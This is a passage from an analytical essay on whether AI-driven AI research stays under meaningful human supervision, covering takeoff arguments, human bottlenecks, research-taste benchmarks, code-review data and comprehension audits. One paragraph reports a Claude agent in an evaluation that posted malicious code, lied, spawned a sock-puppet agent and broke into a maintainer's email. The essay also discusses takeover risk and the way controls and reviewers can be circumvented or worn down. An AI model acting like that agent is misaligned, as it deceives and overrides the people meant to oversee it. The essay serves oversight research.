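The third model is named after a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. The fourth is a reminder that fast progress and human involvement are compatible.

All four scenarios can begin the same way, with AI taking over a small part of the work and people doing the rest. This is a problem for the gradualness argument, because it makes a human-led start weak evidence about which scenario the world is in. Later evidence may not settle the question either. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could call that a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting an explosion could blame poor software and predict that the problem would soon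 disappear. When AI automates more tasks, the optimist about speed sees momentum, and the sceptic replies that the easy tasks went first and the limit is now closer.

The workshop also casts doubt on the word "visible" in the argument's conclusion. The first rounds are visible to the people doing them, but outsiders depend on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Employment figures might not help much, because a company could sideline its researchers well before it stopped hiring them. The report also considers a case in which research speeds up greatly in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems start acting in the world.

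Even insiders might get little notice of the last stage. The report describes AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. Full automation requires AI to set strategy, and evidence of progress on that may not appear until shortly before AI can do it. The report suggests timing how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. This is sensible, but it assumes the rungs are roughly comparable, and the tasks that remain for people may be much harder than the ones AI has already taken over.

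### From gradual to supervised

Even if all three premises are true and humans fully lead the first rounds, two things could still keep human supervision from lasting.

The first problem is that gradual growth can still be fast. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes a scenario based on Hanson's views in which AI raises growth continuously until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. He wrote that this would give people "some chance to react", which is a weak assurance that they would stay involved.

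In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of AI research and development to AI that could automate all of it. He gave about a 10% chance that it would take less than a year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten. These were one person's estimates, made before most of the recent evidence. It's also hard to say whether AI has reached the 20% starting point. Claude leads more than 20% of Anthropic's research tasks, but none of the work was "autonomous" as of August. Still, Davidson's model has automation rising step by step, and it left a real chance that the whole process would take only a few years.

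The time wouldn't be evenly spread, either. As *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains, AI that helps a little shortens the early stages a little, and AI that does most of the research shortens the later stages a lot. So people would have the most time to check each system when the systems were weakest. A board that judged its reaction time by the first few rounds would overestimate what it had left. (The equations behind such forecasts come up again in "How quickly the loop could close".)

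The other problem is that the premises explain only why people are involved at first. People take part in the early rounds because the AI isn't good enough to do without them, and this becomes less true as the AI improves. The next section covers which tasks still need people, and for how long. A company that wants supervision to continue once the AI can do without people has to require it, and has to keep people who understand the work well enough to refuse approval. Participants at the CSET workshop thought that, by default, oversight would probably decline as AI took on more of the research, with less of the output in a form people could read and less time to read it.

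Yudkowsky also noted a difference between uranium and AI in 2013. If someone pushes a cadmium rod into a pile, the uranium doesn't try to push it back out. A capable system pursuing a goal may treat a control as an obstacle and look for a way round it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a case from this year, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The maintainer was a human in the loop in the strict sense, since the change needed that person's agreement, and the agent tried to manipulate that person.

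That was one agent on one task, far from running a company's research, but it also shows how a gradual start can help. Today's systems misbehave in ways that people can catch and study, and developers can use the experience to build better controls before failures become more serious. Fermi could pull the rod out in careful steps because he already understood what was happening inside the pile. If he had only watched the neutron count and assumed it would keep levelling off, Yudkowsky remarks, students on the Chicago campus could have been harmed. A slow start gives people time to gain a similar understanding of AI, but they have to use that time to study the systems.

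### Christiano's warning

In 2018, Christiano expected a slow takeoff to give policymakers time to understand AI and researchers time to try different approaches to safety. He still thought a gradual takeoff could be dangerous, because it would all happen within a few years and people "could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and opened with what he considered his most important point, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He said the previous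 three to six months had looked roughly as one might expect shortly before something went very wrong.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published a few days after the lectures, Christiano gave shorter-range estimates. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. If a takeover would require superintelligence, his figures imply at least a 30% chance of one if superintelligence arrives that soon. These estimates are personal judgements, and he doesn't derive them from a model that others could check. They are relevant here because Christiano is the person most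 closely associated with the gradual view.

His reasons concern whether a process that starts gradually would stay supervised. He thinks that at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, people would quite likely lose control of the systems they were producing. He doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. Slowing down would also be risky, because a rival could steal the models or the methods behind them and carry on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his view that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms.

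Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms, and he admits that few people share this view. He thinks fixing the security would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. That could take up most of the year in which he thinks superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving.

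## The research work that still needs people

The gradualness argument explains why AI needs people at the start. How long it goes on needing them depends on the tasks it does worst. An AI system might write flawless code and run a thousand experiments at once, but it would still have to wait if only a person could tell which results to trust. This is the bottleneck argument:

1. Each turn of the improvement loop takes several kinds of work, and the loop stops if nobody does one of them.
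2. AI can't do at least one of them well enough.
3. So the loop needs a person and can't close.

The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends almost entirely on what "well enough" means in the second. To close the loop, AI only has to choose experiments well enough that the next system is better than the last, even if the best researcher at OpenAI would choose better ones.

### Amdahl's law

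A single human task can also limit the speed of the whole loop. If people still do a share $s$ of the original work at their old pace, and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

If a project used to need 100 days of work, and only a person can do 10 of them, $s$ is 10%. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, that part takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of about 5.3. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 human days would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

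| Human share of the original work | Speed-up of the rest | Overall speed-up | Human share of the time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 10% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.2 times | 9% |
| 1% | 100 times | 50 times | 50% |

In the first row, the human tasks grow from a tenth of the project's time to more than half, although people do the same work as before. This is good for supervision, because people take part in much of the shortened schedule, but it also gives the company a growing reason to automate their work. When AI does its share 100 times faster, cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 to 50. Anyone who relies on Amdahl's law to keep the loop slow therefore needs a reason to expect $s$ to stay where it is.

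A person could also start a second project while AI works on the first. OpenAI's researchers already work this way. In October, more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Overlapping projects can bring a company closer to the tenfold ceiling, but the company can't exceed it without hiring more people or giving each project less human time. Giving each project less time is cheaper than hiring, but it also means less supervision.

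Anthropic has run into the limit in more places than its code review queue. Its employees and their AI models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

### What agents finish on their own

Programming is the most automated part of the work. Before Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The automated share is probably higher, because some of the remaining code came from other software rather than from people, and the company's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more counting scripts and experimental code.

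Claude is also very good at experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would go 52 times faster. But the comparison with a person working on the same code is fair, and people are no longer a bottleneck on this kind of task.

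Debugging takes more initiative. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. It also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, so the exact rate is less certain than the fact that it rose.

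By OpenAI's estimates, people have more left to do. Without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they wouldn't reflect an agent's inability to decide what the company should work on next if nobody asked it to.

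Coding agents' success also varies widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Writing serving code is engineering rather than strategy, so some people may still be needed only because agents still can't do some technical work reliably.

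A success rate for single tasks also understates how much a whole project needs people. Suppose a project has five tasks, and each must succeed before the next can start. If agents complete each task unaided 46% of the time, they finish the whole project about 2% of the time. At 79% they finish about 31% of such projects, and at 99% about 95%. The odds are better in real projects, because an agent can notice a failure and try again. Still, people could remain necessary for most projects while AI does most of the tasks, and this could change quickly once the success rate on each task gets close to 100%.

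Google DeepMind's figures also show AI doing most of the work while still needing people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The 88% figure is more informative about supervision than the share of code that AI writes, because a person can write none of the code and still be the reason a change came out right. However, the figure doesn't distinguish one sentence of guidance from a day of joint work.

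### Choosing the next step

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Anthropic names it as an area where people still have the advantage, and it is the step people most often suggest AI can't do.

The company looked for evidence in its own researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, using those in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a test. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview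 won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so a model had a good chance of winning just by suggesting something different. To check that the judge didn't simply favour AI, the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two percentages give a rough idea of how a model would do on ordinary decisions, though neither measures this directly. If a model wins 64% of the time when the person has chosen badly and 20% when the person has chosen well, it comes out ahead overall only if the person chooses badly more than about two thirds of the time, and few professional researchers choose badly that often. Mythos Preview could therefore have been useful as a second opinion for a researcher who was stuck, but still a poor replacement for that researcher. It is hard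 to know when to ask for a second opinion, because a detour usually looks like progress at the time.

The rise from 51% to 64% over about five months is better evidence than either figure alone, because all the models were tested on the same 129 moments.

Judging whole research proposals seems harder for AI than choosing the next step. In August, Anthropic published TASTE, a test of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them. The best model agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the test can't show whose judgments are right.

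### TasteVal

The most careful test of research taste so far, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), scores the choice of experiments by their results. It gave people and AI models the same eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, it split the work between two roles. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, described each experiment and interpreted the outcome. A "Coder", always the same AI model, wrote and ran the code, with no indication of whether the Researcher was a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI.

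The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on their subject beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat.

The main measure is how much computing power a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14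 months to double.

The models' scores at the end of the 40 hours have improved more slowly. Relative to the expert's, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because gains on this kind of problem usually get harder as the score rises, so slightly better choices can save many hours on the way to a fixed score without raising the final score by much. The saving is valuable to a company short of chips, but "research taste is doubling every three months" would be a misleading summary.

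Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to make the problems more like real research, where nobody supplies a reliable score to aim at. They hid the scoring method on four of the problems and tested two older models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. If Opus 5.5's multiplier also fell by half, it would be a little over 1, which would put the model roughly level with experts who could still see their scores.

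The models' working methods had some weaknesses. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance when nothing had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. These habits show poor judgment about which results to trust, which is part of research taste. On a larger scale, they could fill a company's training recipe with changes that do nothing.

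None of the models invented anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a major component missing from the published literature. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs also found none. Invention isn't clearly a role for people, though, because the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% altered a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, or ordinary progress in AI may not need much invention.

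TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it can't test whether AI knows which problems are worth solving, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. Choosing problems is therefore the best remaining candidate for a human bottleneck in AI research.

### From lines of code to AI progress

A company might merge eight times as much code without developing its next model anywhere near eight times as fast. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

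Part of the excess is work that would never have been worth a person's time. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But no manager would have assigned someone to this for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's work. AI-written code can also be longer than necessary.

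The same gap appears outside the AI companies. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

Even if every line were useful, code is only one input to research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has become faster. A standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results:

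$$8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times as much research. If half of the new code is padding, there is only four times as much useful code, and the researcher gets twice as much research done.

Amdahl's law would set a stricter limit. If half the job is something other than coding and code can't substitute for it, research can't go more than twice as fast, and nobody would have a use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merge far more than that. Either much of the extra code has little value, or code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher builds and tests five versions instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Both are probably true. To the extent that code can replace other work, the human parts of research limit its speed less than Amdahl's law suggests.

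In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research works out what a real fourfold gain would mean. It interprets such a gain as every employee doing everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.

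Faster employees still have to share the same chips, so Redwood assumes that research and development speeds up by $L^{0.55}$, where $L$ is the speed-up of labour. It also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better methods, and the rest to using more computing power to train models. With computing power unchanged, this gives

$$\text{speed-up of AI progress} = \frac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3}$$

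A fourfold speed-up of labour makes research and development about 2.15 times faster and overall AI progress about 1.75 times faster. The formula gives these results for the other estimates:

| Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood's own guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.2 times |
| 2 times (eight times the code, half of it padding) | 1.3 times |
| 2.8 times (eight times the code, all of it useful) | 1.5 times |
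| 4 times (the median answer in Anthropic's survey) | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |

The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, speeding up labour fourfold makes AI progress about 1.3 to 2.1 times faster. Anthropic's estimate was much more reassuring, with a doubling of its progress requiring roughly ten times the gain it was observing. Redwood is very sceptical of this, because it would mean that employees working 40 times faster only doubled the pace of progress.

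These estimates date from the spring and describe one model. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic (see "How quickly the loop could close") points to a larger speed-up than Redwood's guess. The conversion still matters when reading company statistics. OpenAI likewise said in September that its overall progress probably lagged behind its measures of activity. For example, its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI notes that the company also had more computing power by then.

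### Anthropic's three scenarios

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures for the trend. In the first, it stalls. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power, or the supply of chips and electricity might run short. AI would still change the economy as companies learned to use existing systems, but people would keep their role in research. Anthropic doesn't think this is likely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

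The company thinks it is probably heading into the second scenario, in which AI does most of the development work while people continue to set research directions and judge results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This forecast matches the bottleneck argument, because people would be the slowest part of a very fast organisation.

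In the third, AI systems can design and build their successors, and the pace of progress depends on computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Anthropic expects that people would then move most of their effort to overseeing and verifying an expanding "virtual lab" run by AI. People might still supervise, but they would no longer be needed to do the research.

Anthropic is right that the evidence fits the second scenario best, but that is because the scenario comes close to describing the present. The forecast that people will *continue* to set directions is only as good as the reasons for thinking that AI won't learn to, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have strong ones. It says that research taste may be another thing AI systems fail at for a while and then get good at, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

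### Whether research taste will last

The human share of AI research has been shrinking on nearly every measure. Agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest how many colleagues respondents thought they could manage without.

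AI may be starting to supply research ideas too. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. "Helped generate" could mean anything from making a useful suggestion to coming up with the central idea, so this is an early sign at most.

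A defender of the bottleneck argument can reply that choosing problems is different from everything AI has learned so far. Models improve fastest where they can make many attempts and get a quick, reliable score. A company may not know whether a research direction was worth a year of its computing power until the year is over, and nobody runs the alternative to compare. Training AI on so few slow and ambiguous examples could be very hard. This is a good reason to expect choosing problems to be among the last skills AI learns, but a weaker reason to think AI won't learn it, since people also learn research taste from slow, ambiguous feedback, and they see far fewer projects in a career than a model can read about.

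Anthropic instead suggests that the missing skill may matter less than researchers like to think. New ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could keep improving itself for years with mediocre taste and enormous persistence. Jaffe and Sherburn are less sure, because the gains they measured came from tuning and recombining known methods, and progress could slow once such gains run out. How long people stay necessary depends heavily on who is right, and current evidence can't settle that.

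Companies will probably decide many cases on cost before then. Poor research taste wastes computing power, and a model with a multiplier of 0.54, like Opus 5.0 with the scoring hidden, needs almost twice as much as an expert to get the same result. If a series of experiments costs $10 million when a good researcher chooses them, letting the model choose adds about $8.5 million, and employing the researcher costs much less than that. At a multiplier of 2.3, having a person choose the experiments instead of the model more than doubles their cost. The reason to keep people for their taste can therefore become a reason to remove them, and on TasteVal's trend the best models went from clearly worse than the experts to better in less than a year.

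Relying on human researchers also limits any runaway progress in AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of self-improvement by Cunningham and colleagues, progress in AI's methods became self-sustaining under most of the model's assumptions, provided AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, this happened only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. The last few human tasks may therefore affect the speed of the process more than all the tasks AI has already taken over.

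Those tasks may also be harder to do well once AI does everything around them, because people learn which results to trust partly by running experiments themselves and seeing them go wrong. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and others when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". AI research would still need a person when things break, but that person may no longer know enough to help.

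## Whether people understand what they approve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing, but still has to take over when something unusual happens. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents.

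If they are right, human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A company could require a person to approve every change to its models and get that approval every time, while its reviewers understood less and less of the changes. Its records would not show the decline. The reviewer who approves everything unread (see "What counts as a human in the loop") is an extreme case, but real reviewers could drift towards it without anyone intending it.

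### More than anyone can read

Researchers who study AI supervision have mostly worried about AI systems doing work that is too hard for their supervisors to judge, a problem they call "scalable oversight". Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of work will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. Any competent engineer might be able to understand each change an agent makes, but there could still be far too many to follow.

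An Anthropic engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code changes in 2024 would now need eight hours to read them with the same care, because there is eight times as much code. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. If checking one agent workday takes an hour, each researcher already has about three hours of checking to do per day. At ten agent workdays per human workday, each would have ten hours.

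Reviewers can read some changes more carefully than others, skimming a renamed variable but studying a change to the training recipe. But they have to know which changes deserve close attention, and they learn that partly by reading code. Otherwise they have to rely on the agent's own description of what it did.

Some of the people doing this work say they no longer read the code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, barely looks at it. According to his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he has worked on AI for more than fifteen years and helped develop a well-known program for checking mathematical proofs. Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that people are losing "the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for research done by models. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon and sees no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model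 read what another copy wrote. Roon thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any code, though someone who writes none could still read it carefully. Cherny's guide to AI adoption is stronger evidence that people may not understand what they approve. At the step where he placed Anthropic in July, people attend only to exceptions in the work, and nothing in the process requires documentation that a person could understand.

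These few individuals may not be typical. Der Spiegel's report that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line could also be true, because developers can be required to read everything without having the time to do it.

People also used to learn about each other's work by asking for help. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's internal support channels have gone quiet and that one team stopped holding office hours. An Anthropic employee said the small favours colleagues once did for each other created "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. A colleague with that awareness might have noticed an odd-looking change without being asked to review it.

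### Code review on GitHub

Outsiders can't watch the staff of AI companies read code, but developers build a lot of AI software in public. Bodkin and colleagues used GitHub's records to measure how much attention people give to changes in this software. They studied 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects, comparing the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

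The researchers counted a change as AI-assisted if it carried a trace of a coding agent, such as the signature some agents add. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of proposed changes had such a trace, up from 3% at the end of 2025. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. The researchers separately grouped 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, and the first column of this table excludes them. The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

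| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected | June 2026, high-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Human comments per thousand lines reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 370 | 600 | 770 | 730 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.59 |

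The share of changes that someone reviewed stayed near 80% throughout for work without detected AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted work. The gap disappears if projects are weighted by number of core contributors instead of number of changes, so a few busy projects with light review probably account for it.

Comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 54% fewer than in early 2024 on changes without detected AI use, and 64% fewer on AI-assisted ones. Much of the fall came from changes getting longer. Reviewers wrote about 24% fewer comments on each change, but the average change grew by around two thirds without detected AI use and more than doubled with it. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for each change, whatever its length.

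The result would also be the same if the extra lines needed no discussion. The researchers included automatically generated files, which nobody would normally comment on. A reviewer can also read every line and have nothing to add. In this study, only about a quarter of changes outside the high-volume accounts drew any comment on a specific line. People may have discussed a change elsewhere, and because the count covers only human comments, it would leave out small mistakes that an AI reviewer pointed out first. Nor does a comment prove understanding, because someone can correct the spelling of a variable's name without knowing what the variable does.

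The comparison between AI-assisted and other work is weaker still, because an unknown share of the "other" work also came from AI. The data are good evidence that reviewers are spreading their attention over more code, but only weak evidence that they understand less of it.

The high-volume accounts may be the best guide to where AI companies are going, because each one produces more changes than colleagues can easily read. Other people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. Part of that drop comes from projects that joined the data later, and in projects active throughout, the June figure was 44%. The researchers defined the group by volume alone, so some of these accounts may use ordinary automation instead of AI.

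### Learning with an AI assistant

Even a reviewer with enough time might not be able to spot the problems. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people who use AI to write code learn how that code works. The study gave 52 software developers two short tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half of the developers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

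The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The researchers think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out what had gone wrong. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

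Results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
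| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may simply have been more curious. Still, the people who had AI write the code and then asked about it finished only four or five minutes later than those who never asked. If that difference held up in a larger trial, anyone who wanted to understand AI-written code could do so in fairly little extra time.

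Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This makes the result more relevant to AI companies, where experienced engineers constantly work with unfamiliar code. But the study covered only one library and about an hour of work. It also shows people failing to learn something new, whereas Bainbridge worried about experts losing skills they already had. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which require even less user involvement, to have a larger effect.

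Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence on people who already supervise agents. Users who have to approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position and didn't run their own experiment. Some of the studies they cite are about activities other than supervising agents, such as writing essays.

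Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so a model trained on those approvals could learn to write such summaries, which would make the next reviewer less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. They present it as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

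Inattention can also make AI look better than it is. Anthropic says that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and it treats this as a sign that Claude's code works. Working code probably explains most of the decline. But people also make fewer corrections when they stop checking, and Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. If users became less attentive and the work stayed the same, the measured success rate could rise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them, which would help distinguish better AI from less careful people.

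### A minimum level of understanding

Nobody can understand everything about a large system, so a company that wants its reviewers to understand what they approve has to decide how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person who is above it can do three things:

- find errors in the AI's output beyond checking that it looks plausible
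- rebuild the reasoning behind the output, under time pressure, when something has gone wrong
- recognise when the work has gone outside safe limits and should stop

This requires less than being able to do the job by hand. A software engineer could forget the exact syntax of a programming language and still pass, but would have to know what the code assumes, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way. Lin and colleagues want companies to test engineers on this without AI help, for example by inserting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. An engineer who can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI is a warning sign.

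Lin and colleagues also claim that supervision collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. They argue that AI makes up for what people don't know during routine work, so nobody notices the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. More reliable AI could make this worse by giving people fewer failures to learn from. The argument makes sense, but they don't show that a sharp threshold exists or measure where it is. Understanding might decline gradually and only appear to collapse because serious failures are rare.

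### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that could stop a company's work. In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to see whether they understand it. The process has six stages:

1. Auditors with the same expertise as the company's researchers learn how its systems work, which might take about two weeks.
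2. They follow the company's code changes, experiments and planned releases, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose a "contribution" to audit, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe. It may include the work of hundreds of agents. They choose some contributions at random and others because something looks risky.
4. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display the code but not to answer questions.
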